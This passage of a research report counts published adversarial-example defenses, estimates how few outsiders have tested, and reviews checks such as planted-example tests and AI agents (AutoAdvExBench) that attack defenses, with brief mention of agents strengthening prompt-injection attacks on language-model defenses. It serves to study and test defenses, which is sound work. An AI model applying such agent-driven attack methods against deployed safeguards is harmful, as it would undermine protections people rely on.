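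The total also depends on the words "published" and "peer-reviewed", because two of the nine defenses in the 2022 audit came from preprints. Without those two, the studies cited in 2025 cover 32 defenses from 29 papers, and the 2017 audit also included some work from outside the main conferences. So the citations barely support "over thirty" for defenses and fall just short for papers. The statement still holds, because adding the seven papers from the 2018 audit would bring the number of papers to 36.

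The 42 also include partial breaks, and defenses that fell short of their claims but still added some robustness. A total like this can only grow, whether new defenses are getting better or worse. Carlini, who has probably broken more defenses than anyone, says he doesn't know whether they are improving.

### Defenses that appear twice

No defense appears in more than one row of the table above, but adding other studies would soon create overlaps. The 2020 audit covered thirteen defenses, and the 2021 audit covered nine, four of which were also in the 2020 audit. Together they cover 13 + 9 − 4 = 18 different defenses, not 22.

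| Defense in both audits | 2020 result | 2021 result on CIFAR-10 | Also tested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Circumvented | Gained less than 25 points | RobustBench |
| Noise-based detector | Circumvented | Gained up to 31.9 points | – |
| Error-correcting codes | Circumvented | Gained less than 25 points | – |
| Diverse networks | Circumvented | Slightly worse than no defense | Croce and Hein's re-test |

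The double counting is worse if the question is how many defenses failed. The correct total from the two audits is thirteen breaks, all from the 2020 audit. Adding the seven defenses that added less than 25 points on CIFAR-10 in the 2021 audit would give twenty, but three of those were already among the thirteen. The other four shouldn't count as breaks because Mahmood and colleagues didn't test the developers' claims.

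The diverse networks of Pang and colleagues are especially easy to count more than once. Mahmood and colleagues point out that another large study had tested them, besides the three in the table. They also compare their choice of defenses with those in several earlier studies, which makes it easier to combine the results without counting anything twice. Croce and Hein's re-test and the 2020 audit share at least two more papers, the one on ME-Net and one in which Pang and colleagues propose a new training objective.

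Matching defenses by name can count the same defense twice, because names vary between tables. The diverse networks are "Ensemble Diversity" in one table and "ADP" in another. Matching by first author and year can merge different defenses. The 2020 audit includes two papers from 2020 by Pang and colleagues, and two from 2019 by different groups whose first author is called Yang. Merging each pair would give a total of eleven defenses instead of thirteen. Matching by the paper's full title is safer.

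### Six and a half, seven or eight

The 2018 audit broke six of nine defenses fully and one partially. Later writers have quoted this result in several ways, and at least one of the variants comes from the audit itself.

| Source | Date | Reported as broken | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the audit | February 2018 | 7 | 8 |
| Final version of the audit | 2018 | 6, plus 1 partly | 9 |
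| Blog summary | August 2018 | 7 | 9 |
| *AutoAdvExBench* | 2025 | 8 | Not given |
| *Auto-ART* | 2026 | 7 | Not given |

In the first version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues wrote that seven of eight defenses relied on masked gradients and that they had circumvented all seven. Their summary table listed Defense-GAN at 0% accuracy under attack. The final version lists it at 55%, which changed one of the full breaks into a partial one. The final version also adds cascade adversarial training, which held up, bringing the number of defenses from eight to nine.

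A writer who says "seven" may therefore be quoting the first version correctly or counting the final version's full and partial breaks together. The blog summary of Athalye and colleagues' paper gives seven out of nine, so it uses the final total but doesn't distinguish full from partial breaks. *Auto-ART* also says that the audit broke seven defenses, which is at most a small error.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues say that the 2018 paper broke eight defenses, a count that is harder to justify. The first version of that paper did examine eight, but one of them, the adversarial training of Mądry's group, survived. Carlini helped write both papers, so even people who did the work can get the number wrong seven years later. Counting eight full breaks instead of six raises the share of the nine defenses broken from 67% to 89%.

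*Auto-ART* makes a larger error about Croce and Hein's re-test. It says the re-test found published scores to be more than 10 points too high "in most cases", but this was true for 18 of 55 models, or 33%. Elsewhere it says "often", which is vague but fair.

Totals given without numbers are the hardest to check. In the February 2018 version of the audit, Athalye and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, strong attacks could defeat every defense published in a peer-reviewed venue up to then. They cited five papers. The statement was out of date within about three months, because ICLR then published the defense from Mądry's group, which the same audit had found to hold up.

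Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) write in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that researchers have proposed hundreds of defenses but that "only a handful" have held up their claims. This is reasonable if "held up" means that a defense survived a serious attack by outsiders, which excludes defenses that nobody has attacked. Those defenses haven't been shown to fail, though many readers will take the sentence to mean that hundreds did. The four audits in which attackers had full knowledge of the model covered only 41 defenses between 2017 and 2022, and Croce and Hein took their models from 35 papers, some of which the audits also covered.

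## How many defenses exist, and what share has been checked

Coverage is the share of published defenses that someone other than their developers has attacked. Calculating it requires knowing how many defenses exist, and nobody keeps a register of them. The best available count is a by-product of *AutoAdvExBench*, the 2025 benchmark that tests whether AI language models can break defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched ten years of papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, to find as many working defenses as they could.

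### From 612,495 papers to 46

| Step | Papers left | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Papers collected from arXiv | 612,495 | – |
| Possibly about adversarial examples | Just over 10,000 | 1.7% |
| Possibly about defenses | 1,652 | 16% |
| Certainly defenses, with public code, and different from each other | 211 | 13% |
| Code that still ran | 46 | 22% |

The first filter was a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that learns which words are typical of a topic. It can miss a defense described in unusual terms, and no later step could recover that paper. It may well have missed some, because Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples reached 13,697 entries in September 2025, about a third more than the filter kept. Part of the difference must come from papers added to the list after the search, and the list may also define the topic more broadly.

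Next, the researchers gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, a few examples and had it pick out the papers on defenses. They accepted a "relatively high" rate of false positives to avoid missing real defenses, so some of the 1,652 papers don't propose one. These are most likely surveys, attack papers and theoretical work on robustness.

For the third step, they dropped every paper without a link to GitHub or another popular site for sharing code, and went through the rest by hand. They kept a paper if it certainly proposed a defense, had public code and differed enough from the others. They removed most of the dozens of variants of adversarial training in this step, so 211 is too low a count of defenses with public code, and the drop from 1,652 to 211 doesn't mean that only 13% of defense papers come with code.

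Finally, they tried to run the code from the 211 papers and removed 165 whose code still didn't work after a few hours of effort. The usual obstacles were outdated software libraries and missing instructions for installing the code or training a model. Carlini, Rando and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the papers wrong, and that in many cases they just couldn't set up the right software. The remaining 46 papers gave them 51 implementations.

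### Why 1,652 is neither a ceiling nor a floor

The second step comes closest to a count of all defense papers, but it has errors in both directions. Let $p$ be the share of the 1,652 papers that really propose a defense, and $r$ the share of all real defense papers that the first two filters kept. The true number of defense papers is then

$$N = 1652 \times \frac{p}{r}.$$

If 70% of the papers are real defense papers ($p$) and the filters caught 90% of those that exist ($r$), there are about 1,285 defense papers. If $p$ is 90% and $r$ is 70%, there are about 2,124. These percentages are only examples. Someone could estimate $p$ to within about seven percentage points with fairly little work, by reading 200 of the papers chosen at random. Estimating $r$ is harder because it requires finding defenses that the filters missed.

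The figure is approximate for other reasons too. It is a count of papers, and some papers propose several defenses. The benchmark is limited to images, but the 1,652 papers may include defenses for text, speech or malware detectors. The count excludes papers that never appeared on arXiv and anything published since the search. Elsewhere in the same paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues mention "hundreds of papers" on defending image classifiers, which suggests that they don't take 1,652 literally either.

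The figure seems about right. Carlini estimated in February 2020 that researchers had submitted between 50 and 100 defenses to each of the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. That is 150 to 300 a year, or roughly 1,000 to 2,100 over seven years at the same pace. The comparison is loose because researchers often resubmit rejected papers to the next conference, and many defenses go to other conferences and journals.

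### Other denominators

The largest possible denominator is the number of all papers on adversarial examples. Carlini's 13,697 entries and the 2,806 that Waseda University had added by September 1, 2026 make 16,503. This total includes papers on attacks and other subjects besides defenses, and some recent additions are only loosely related to the topic. Those from August 2026 include a paper on detecting SQL injection (an attack on databases) and one on hiding which websites a person visits through the Tor network. If a sixth of the 16,503 were about defenses, as in the *AutoAdvExBench* search, there would be about 2,700 defense papers. That is a rough guess, because many of the newer papers are about language models and robots.

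The list is more useful for showing how fast the field has grown. Carlini (2018), a reading list for beginners last updated in November 2019, still described it as "all 1000+ adversarial example papers". The list grew roughly tenfold over the next six years. The two audits published before that date covered 19 defenses. Adding the full-knowledge audits of 2020 and 2022 and the breaks of the honeypots defense, AI-Guardian and Sabre raises the number to 44, little more than double. Unless defenses became a much smaller part of the field, the share of them that experts have attacked by hand has fallen.

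A narrower denominator is the number of defenses submitted to a leading conference, or the number it accepted. Submissions include a lot of work that nobody will rely on. Carlini writes that many defenses posted on arXiv have obvious flaws and never get accepted, which he considers natural. He worries about the broken defenses that leading conferences accept. Accepted papers are the better denominator for that concern because readers are more likely to trust them.

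Acceptance at a conference doesn't count as an outside check, because reviewers judge the developers' evaluation and don't normally attack the defense themselves. Carlini points out that there are too few qualified reviewers. With 50 to 100 defenses submitted to a conference, one or two will probably go to people who aren't experts in this kind of testing, and a few bad ones will get in by luck.

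### Coverage under different choices

The share of defenses checked should include those that outsiders attacked but did not break. The four full-knowledge audits and the three single breaks covered 41 papers, including the two whose adversarial training survived. A more generous count adds the 35 papers in Croce and Hein's re-test and the 68 works in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table, for a total of 144. That total counts papers more than once if they appear in several sources, and outsiders tested many of the papers only with an automatic attack.

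| Attacked by outsiders | Out of | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 9 defenses in the 2018 audit | 9 that met its rule at ICLR 2018 | 100% |
| The same 9 | 12 defense papers accepted there | 75% |
| 11 defenses in the 2020 audit | 150 to 300 submitted to three conferences | 4% to 7% |
| 144 papers, with overlaps | 1,652 possible defense papers | 9% |
| 41 papers attacked by hand | 1,652 possible defense papers | 2.5% |
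| 30 known breaks | 1,652 possible defense papers | 1.8% |
| 30 known breaks | 13,697 papers on adversarial examples | 0.2% |

The third row covers ICLR 2020, ICML 2019 and NeurIPS 2019, assuming these are Carlini's "most recent" conferences. They supplied eleven of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 audit. If they accepted a quarter of the defenses submitted, the audit covered 15% to 29% of the accepted ones. So even a large audit by leading experts probably left most of the defenses at those conferences unchecked.

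The 100% in the first row is a real result, but it covers only one conference in one year. Coverage of the whole literature is low under any reasonable choice, and only a very large error in the 1,652 would change that. The 41 papers would make up 10% of the total only if there were 410 defense papers, which means three quarters of the 1,652 would have to be false positives even if the filters had missed nothing. Counting attacks that the tally misses could also raise coverage, but reaching 10% of 1,652 would take more than 120 additional papers.

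Every defense counted in the numerator also has to be in the denominator. Dividing the 30 known breaks by the 211 distinct defenses with code gives 14%, but this isn't a valid coverage figure. The known breaks include seven detectors from the 2017 audit whose developers had not released their code, so those seven can't be among the 211.

The share checked is probably higher among defenses that people use or build on, because outsiders tend to test prominent ones. RobustBench, for example, includes the adversarial training of Mądry's group, which counts as one paper out of 1,652 although dozens of later defenses are variants of it. Weighting the share by citations would make it more informative for someone choosing a defense.

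### Tests by the developers

Most defenses have been tested only by their developers. Those tests have become more demanding. Among audited defenses, the share whose developers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and 77% (ten of thirteen) in 2020.

Part of the rise may come from how the researchers chose the defenses. The 2018 audit, unlike the 2017 one, included only defenses whose developers claimed they withstand attackers with full knowledge, and developers who make that claim are more likely to have tested against such attackers. The improvement is probably real, but the two audits covered different kinds of defenses.

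More testing by developers doesn't raise coverage, and it didn't keep any defense in the 2020 audit from being broken. Tramèr and colleagues found that developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without working out how to change it for their own, so the attack wasn't really adaptive.

Carlini blames incentives more than bad faith. Someone who has spent six months building a defense has little reason to try hard to break it, because success would leave them with a negative result they couldn't publish.

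### Code that is missing or no longer runs

Outsiders can check a defense much more easily if they have its code. Developers had released code for three of the ten detectors audited in 2017. Athalye and colleagues found complete code for four of the nine defenses they examined in 2018. Developers provided code for all thirteen defenses examined in 2020, though some did so only on request.

Released code doesn't stay usable for long. In the *AutoAdvExBench* search, the public code for about four out of five of the 211 defenses wouldn't run. One failed project needed version 0.11 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that has since changed a great deal. Sixteen of the 51 implementations that ran still use TensorFlow's first major version. Some defenses worked only after their developers helped.

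The 2018 and 2020 audits mostly avoided this problem because they covered defenses from the previous year or two, whose developers still remembered the details. Anyone who wanted to check a typical 2017 defense today would first have to repair it. The backlog therefore takes more work to clear every year, even if no new defenses appear.

### Graph neural networks: 49 defenses, seven attacked

Surveys of neighboring fields sometimes state exactly how many defenses they considered, which makes their coverage easier to calculate. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) does this for models that classify the items in a network using the items' features and the links between them. Such a model might sort scientific papers by subject, using each paper's words and citations. The attacker adds or removes a limited number of links.

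Researchers found 49 defenses published at major conferences and in major journals, sorted them by method and attacked seven, or 14%. They chose one from nearly every category they tested, usually the most cited one with public code, before running any experiments. They left out ten defenses based on robust training and three in a miscellaneous group. Excluding those 13, they attacked seven of 36, or 19%.

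None of the seven was as robust as its developers had reported. Most were at best slightly better than an undefended model, and some were worse. One of them, SVD-GCN, replaces the network of links with a simplified version, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes. The simplification also makes the gradients unstable, much as rounding does for images. For the attack only, the researchers replaced the simplification with an estimate of how well each new link fits the network's main patterns, because links that fit well survive the simplification. They attacked with those links, and accuracy fell to 9% in one test.

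Almost none of the 49 papers had included an adaptive attack, about five years after the first audit of image defenses, so the practice didn't spread automatically from one field to the next. The seven failures don't represent all 49 defenses, because the researchers left out robust training, which includes the graph version of adversarial training. Adversarial training is the family of defenses that has held up best on images.

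### Backdoors: 183 papers

The largest survey is about backdoors, a different kind of attack in which someone tampers with a model's training so that it misbehaves whenever a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture, appears in the input. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) covers 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025. All but two come from nine leading AI and security conferences, and the other two present older defenses that researchers often use for comparison. Abad and colleagues note that the full literature is much larger, and they recorded the details of each paper they read in a file that others can extend.

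About 58% of the defenses in the survey came with some consideration of an adaptive attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). That is lower than the 77% in the 2020 audit of image defenses, but it may be more typical because the survey covers a whole list of conferences rather than a hand-picked set. About 80% of the papers in the survey provide code. If the same were true of defenses against adversarial examples, about 1,300 of the 1,652 papers would have code, about six times the 211 that Carlini, Rando and colleagues kept. The real number is probably lower, because the 1,652 include false positives and papers that no leading conference accepted.

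Abad and colleagues also tested 16 of the defenses, about 9% of those they surveyed. They chose only defenses whose code they could run, so the selection favors well-maintained work. They used five existing attacks instead of designing one for each defense, so the results test how well the defenses carry over to new conditions and are not a count of broken defenses.

Over 73% of the surveyed defenses had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which have small pictures, and only about 20% on ImageNet, which has larger ones. When Abad and colleagues ran their selection of defenses on ImageNet, only Metasift stopped the attacks and kept the model useful. The others either failed to stop the backdoor or ruined accuracy on ordinary pictures. Even this limited check took more than 170 days of computing time for 2,798 successful runs, or about an hour and a half each.

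### Surveys without a total

Other surveys also find that testing is weak, but they can't be used to calculate a percentage. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) reports that the "vast majority" of the detectors it reviews were not evaluated against adaptive attacks. Their developers showed that the detectors could catch certain fixed attacks and concluded that they could catch all attacks. Most of the claims also imply far higher robust accuracy than the best robust classifiers achieve, which is a good reason to doubt them even before anyone writes an attack.

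For language models, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) criticizes "multiple defenses" for leaving out adaptive attacks and cites four of them. It describes the same pattern emerging as with adversarial examples. Those four papers are useful ones to check again, but calculating the share of prompt-injection defenses that were not tested against adaptive attacks would also require knowing how many were tested against them by their developers.

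## Cheaper ways to check the remaining defenses

Outsiders have attacked only about one in forty defense papers by hand, and a single break can take an expert hours even when the code still runs. Three other methods take less work and give some information about the rest. Each needs different materials, so one may work on a defense that another can't check.

| Method | What it needs | Which defenses it suits | Main result |
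|---|---|---|---|
| Planting adversarial examples | Working code for the defense and for the developers' attack | Most classifiers and detectors | Flagged 11 of 13 weak evaluations |
| Comparing detectors with classifiers | The published figures | Detectors | 12 of 14 claims look implausible |
| AI agents | Working code for the defense | Any whose code runs | Broke 37% of 51 implementations |

### Planting adversarial examples

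When a developer's attack fails, either the defense is robust or the attack is weak, and the score looks the same in both cases. Zimmermann and colleagues distinguish the two by running the attack on a model that is known to have an adversarial example for every picture. If the attack can't find those examples, its failure against the real defense is only weak evidence that the defense is robust.

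They build this model out of the defense itself. In most networks, the early layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer turns the features into a score for each label. The test keeps the early layers and replaces the last one:

1. Take a test picture and make 999 copies with random changes inside the permitted limit. Make one more copy at the edge of the limit, with every pixel shifted up or down by the full amount.
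2. Run the original and all the copies through the early layers to get their features.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the original and the 999 copies, and another label to the copy at the edge. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the picture.
4. Run the developers' attack on the new model, starting from the original picture, and record whether it finds a permitted change that switches the label.

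Let $f^*$ be the early layers, $g$ the new last layer, $x$ the original picture and $x_b$ the copy at the edge. The new model is $h(x) = g(f^*(x))$, and by construction

$$h(x_b) \neq h(x), \qquad \text{with no pixel of } x_b \text{ more than } \varepsilon \text{ away from } x.$$

So an attack that finds no adversarial example for $h$ on this picture has missed one. The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 pictures from CIFAR-10 and set the pass mark at 0.95.

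The test also has to be hard enough. If a large share of the permitted changes switch the label, any attack will pass, so the researchers also try random changes and record how often those succeed. They can make the test harder by moving the line between the two labels closer to the planted copy, but if they move it too close, even a good attack may fail. They advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that random changes do much worse.

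The researchers tried three attacks on a defense by Mustafa and colleagues. The developers' own attack left 32.32% robust accuracy, a better gradient attack left 8.16%, and FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, left 0.71%. As the researchers made the test harder, FAB kept finding the planted examples while the other two attacks' scores dropped. The test therefore identified the best of the three attacks without using the accuracy figures.

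When a defense uses a detector, the planted example has to be one that the detector doesn't flag. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this test, because the detector may rarely flag the new model's pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack has to find a planted example that the detector does flag, and they require an attack to pass both tests.

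### Eleven of thirteen

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of thirteen defenses. Other researchers had already broken eleven of these defenses, and the test flagged the evaluations of nine of those eleven. It also flagged the evaluations of the two defenses that nobody had broken yet. This set of thirteen differs from the one in the 2020 audit, though at least five defenses are in both.

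One of those two was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues. Their attack scored 0.04 on the test, so it missed the planted example in 96% of the pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues found in the code that some layers kept updating their internal averages during the attack, which changed the model being attacked. They froze those layers and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to 1.0, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

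The other was ML-LOO, a detector that relies on estimates of how much each part of the input contributes to the model's answer. Its developers had evaluated it with an attack that ignored the detector, and that attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that fools the classifier while imitating the internal features of an ordinary picture. Their attack scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%. The test had therefore correctly flagged two defenses before anyone had broken them, which is better evidence for it than the nine it flagged that were already known to be broken.

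The two misses have different causes. Sen and colleagues used a sound attack on their defense, a combination of networks with different numerical precision, but mistakenly set it to move each picture away from the label the model had predicted instead of the correct label. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted-example test can't detect this error because the new model labels every original picture correctly, so the predicted and correct labels are the same.

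The second miss is less worrying because the test was plainly too easy. For a defense by Zhang and Wang, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, even after the researchers raised the number of copies from 999 to 9,999. The developers' attack passed the test, but anyone who looked at the random success rate would have treated the result as inconclusive.

### What a failed test means

A failed test discredits the evaluation, but the defense may still work. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to finding a mistake in line 9 of a proof. The theorem may still be true, but nobody has a reason to believe it yet. They think critics should be able to dismiss a robustness claim the same way, without first breaking the defense.

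All thirteen defenses were weak, so we can't tell from the study how often the test would flag a good evaluation of a strong defense. The closest evidence is that four of the improved attacks that broke these defenses also failed the test. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a sign that even stronger attacks exist, which is plausible. Two of the four came from AutoAttack, including the one used on Zhang and Xu's model, so the 36.45% that Croce and Hein measured for that model may still be too high.

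The experiments took about 2,500 hours of computing on single graphics cards, or roughly 190 hours per defense, partly because every picture needs its own last layer. Even so, the test takes much less expert time than designing a new attack. Some defenses, such as those that classify a picture by its nearest neighbors, need an adapted test, and a few designs may have no workable test.

The bigger limitation is that the code for both the defense and the developers' attack has to run. In the search for defenses to include in *AutoAdvExBench*, about four out of five with public code wouldn't run.

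### From detectors to classifiers

Detectors can be checked without any code. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Florian Tramèr proves that a good detector can always be used to build a good classifier. A claim about detection therefore implies a claim about classification, where researchers know much more about what is possible.

Suppose a detector is robust on a picture $x$ up to a distance ε. This means that it labels $x$ correctly without flagging it, and that it either flags or correctly labels every altered version within ε. The following procedure turns it into a classifier that never flags anything and is robust up to ε/2. Given a possibly altered picture $\hat{x}$:

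1. Run the detector. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it flags $\hat{x}$, search the pictures within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that it doesn't flag, and use the label of that picture.

The attacker has moved the picture by at most ε/2, so the original $x$ lies inside the search area. The detector doesn't flag $x$, so the search always has something to find. It may find a different picture $x'$ instead, but that picture can't be far from the original:

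$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The detector never returns a wrong label within ε, so the label of $x'$ is also correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

This classifier is impractical because the search is infeasible for a large network, but it needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Developers who report a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are therefore implicitly claiming that a slow classifier can reach 90% at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that limit.

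### Twelve doubtful detectors

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Few of their papers report robust accuracy directly, so he often had to calculate a lower bound from the error rates they do report:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{false alarms} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{ordinary errors}).$$

For example, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had 20% false alarms, 19% missed attacks and 5% ordinary errors on CIFAR-10, which implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at half the distance. The best classifier at that distance reached 10%. The detector's developers had tested it with adaptive attacks, and ICML had picked the paper for a long talk. On handwritten digits, they claimed robustness at a distance greater than the average gap between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could often turn one digit into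 another.

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors imply a classifier more robust than any that existed. The table shows, in percentages, the four CIFAR-10 claims that use a per-pixel limit. The noise-based detector is the one from the 2020 audit.

| Detector | Claimed limit | Claimed accuracy, at least | Half the limit | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | 4/255 | 96 | 2/255 | 85 |
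| Noise-based detector | 8/255 | 66 | 4/255 | 79 |
| Lee and colleagues | 20/255 | 81 | 10/255 | 59 |
| Li and colleagues | 26/255 | 80 | 13/255 | 44 |

Classifiers have improved since then, so some of these comparisons may have changed. But the highest best known score in RobustBench's April 2026 table is 73.71% at 8/255, and none of those models can score higher at a larger limit. The claims by Lee and colleagues and Li and colleagues are therefore still beyond anything on the leaderboard.

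ML-LOO isn't one of the 14, but it would probably have failed this check too. Its claimed 99% was for a limit of 8/255, so it should be compared with 79%. Allowing for 5% false alarms, the claim would look plausible only if the underlying classifier mislabeled about 15% of ordinary pictures.

### How far to trust the comparison

The check depends on the assumption that a slow classifier can't be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr admits that nobody knows this for certain. He points out that adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training pictures, so a lack of computing power doesn't seem to limit its robustness on new pictures. More training data helps, but the slow classifier has no more data than the detector.

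Certified defenses offer some further support. One certified classifier has a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector has 37% at 8/255. With both limits doubled, the figures are 33% and 32%. Weak attacks can't inflate these numbers, and they fit the predicted factor of two closely. The comparison is a little less meaningful for certified defenses, though, because a slow method could do better by checking every permitted change one at a time.

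Passing the check is no evidence that a detector works. The noise-based detector passed because its claim was modest, but Tramèr and colleagues had already broken it. The other detector that passed, by Jha and colleagues, claimed at least 30% on ImageNet, below the 55% that the best classifier reached at half the limit.

Failing the check is much stronger evidence. Attacks have broken many of the 14, some of them in the audit by Carlini and Wagner. But three of the 12 exceed the best classifier by only 7, 4 and 2 points, so their claims are less suspicious than the others'. The sample isn't random, because Tramèr chose detectors partly for having figures he could convert. Some papers give only a single overall detection score, which isn't enough to calculate a bound.

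### Handing the attack to an AI agent

The planted-example test and the comparison with classifiers both cast doubt on a claim without attacking the defense. *AutoAdvExBench* uses AI agents to attack it. These agents are language models that can run code and react to the results. Carlini, Rando and colleagues give the agent the defense's source code, a function that runs the defense, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how far each pixel may change. The agent can also have the paper describing the defense, but that didn't help in early experiments. It has to return 1,000 altered pictures, and it succeeds if the defense fails the half-of-clean test on them.

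General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues then built an agent that works through four steps, as a human attacker would. The numbers show how many of the 51 implementations Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defenses in their March 2025 preprint, got through each step:

1. Write code that runs the defense on a picture and returns a score for every label (31).
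2. Make that code differentiable, so that it produces a usable gradient (22).
3. Try a single step along the gradient to check that it points in a helpful direction (13).
4. Extend this to a many-step attack (11).

The published version, from July 2025, has better results with newer models. Carlini, Rando and colleagues also tested the agents on 24 exercises from a self-study course. These are real defenses that the course's developers rewrote to be as short and clear as possible.

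| Agent | Real implementations broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The agents could evidently attack this kind of defense, since they broke most of the exercises, but they struggled with research code. Carlini, Rando and colleagues draw the same conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest example, because it broke nearly as many exercises as Opus 4 but less than half as many real implementations.

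The models had particular trouble with old code. In the March 2025 runs, none of them broke any of the 16 defenses written for TensorFlow 1. Carlini, Rando and colleagues found that the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version and spent most of their time on the resulting errors. This is a problem for clearing the backlog, which contains a lot of code from the TensorFlow 1 years.

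The March runs cost from $0.51 per defense with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 with OpenAI's o1. Even at the higher price, one attempt on each of the 211 distinct defenses with public code would cost about $790. Getting the code to run would be a much bigger obstacle than the price.

### Results from 2025, models from 2026

No results from 2026 models on *AutoAdvExBench* appear to be public. In March 2026, the newest model on the project's page of agent logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, was still Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

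Models have improved a great deal since Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, describes a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare that model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have stronger cyber capabilities overall than any of its earlier models. Most of this progress is in work on ordinary software, but that work also involves reading messy code and fixing errors, which the 2025 agents found difficult. The 37% is therefore probably far too low for a current model.

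Agents have also been effective at attacking language models and their defenses. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants raised the success rate of attacks on three published prompt-injection defenses by up to 50–60%. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones.

### When the agent fails

An agent's successful attack is fairly easy to check, because anyone can run the defense on the altered pictures. It still may not count as a break of the published defense, because the agent may have attacked a weaker copy.

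A failure is much harder to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 implementations, and on 29 of those it never got a usable gradient, so it hadn't really begun the attack. In one later failure, it replaced a step that had no gradient with a made-up step that only added up the pixel values. The agent never found a way around a defense that masked its gradients. Masking is the most common reason for false robustness claims, so these agents were weakest against the defenses that most needed checking.

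A simple calculation shows how little a failure changes. Let $b$ be the share of the 51 implementations that a competent attacker could break, and assume that all the breaks by the best combination of agents are real. It broke 37%, so among the implementations it failed to break, the share that are still breakable is

$$\frac{b - 0.37}{1 - 0.37}.$$

For example, someone who thought a defense had an 80% chance of being breakable ($b = 80\%$) should still put that chance at about 68% after the agents had failed to break it.

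The logs can help in interpreting a failure, because a full attack with a working gradient is more informative than a run in which the agent couldn't load the model. The planted-example test would also help, since it works with any kind of attack. An attack's failure against the real defense deserves some weight only if the attack finds the planted examples, and passing this test is only a minimum requirement for a good attack.

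## What failure rate the counts support

The claim that most defenses fail could refer to any of three numbers. The known-broken share is the number of defenses someone has broken divided by the number published. The broken share among attacked defenses is the same number divided by the number that outsiders have attacked. The failure rate is the share of published defenses that would break if competent attackers tried them all. Readers usually take the claim to mean the failure rate, which nobody has measured.

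The three are easy to mix up. Zimmermann and colleagues write that "most published defenses are later broken by stronger attacks". Taken literally, this describes the known-broken share, which is only about 2%. The statement is true of the defenses that outsiders have attacked by hand, and the failure rate may also be above half.

### From 1.8% to 99.3%

Suppose there are $N$ published defenses, outsiders have attacked $n$ of them, and $b$ of those broke. The remaining $N - n$ defenses could all be sound or could all be breakable, so the failure rate $\theta$ lies in the range

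$$\frac{b}{N} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{b + N - n}{N}.$$

Carlini, Rando and colleagues found 1,652 possible defense papers ($N$), and outsiders attacked the defenses of 41 papers by hand ($n$). If the number broken ($b$) is 30, a round number close to the "over thirty" that researchers quote, then 73% of the attacked defenses are broken and the failure rate is between 1.8% and 99.3%. A fuller tally, which includes partial breaks and smaller shortfalls, has 39 broken papers and gives a range of 2.4% to 99.9%.

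The range stays this wide because its width, the upper limit minus the lower, is $(N - n)/N$, the share of defenses that nobody has attacked. That share doesn't depend on $b$, so settling which of the 41 papers really failed wouldn't narrow the range. To narrow it to 20 percentage points by attacking more defenses, outsiders would have to cover about 1,320 papers. The upper limit also assumes that the defenses which survived an attack are sound. If a better attack could still break them, the limit is 100%.

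The alternative is to assume something about the defenses nobody has attacked. If a share $q$ of them would break, then

$$\theta = \frac{b + q\,(N - n)}{N}.$$

The table shows how several assumptions change the range, using the same illustrative numbers.

| Assumption | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% to 99.3% |
| Unattacked defenses fail no more often than attacked ones | 1.8% to 73% |
| Unattacked defenses fail at least as often as attacked ones | 73% to 99.3% |
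| Between 50% and 90% of unattacked defenses would break | 51% to 90% |
| The attacked papers are a random sample of all papers | About 57% to 86%, with 95% confidence |

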